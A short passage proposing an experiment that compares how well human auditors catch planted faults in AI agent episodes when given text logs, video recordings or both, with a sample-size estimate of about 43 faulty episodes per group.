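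Researchers could use agents like these for a fair comparison, because each episode leaves both a log and a recording. One group of auditors would get only the text, another only the video and a third both. The researchers would plant faults in some episodes so that they could check the verdicts without relying on another reader. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 65% and 90%, they would need about 43 independent verdicts on faulty episodes in each group, plus good episodes to measure false alarms.
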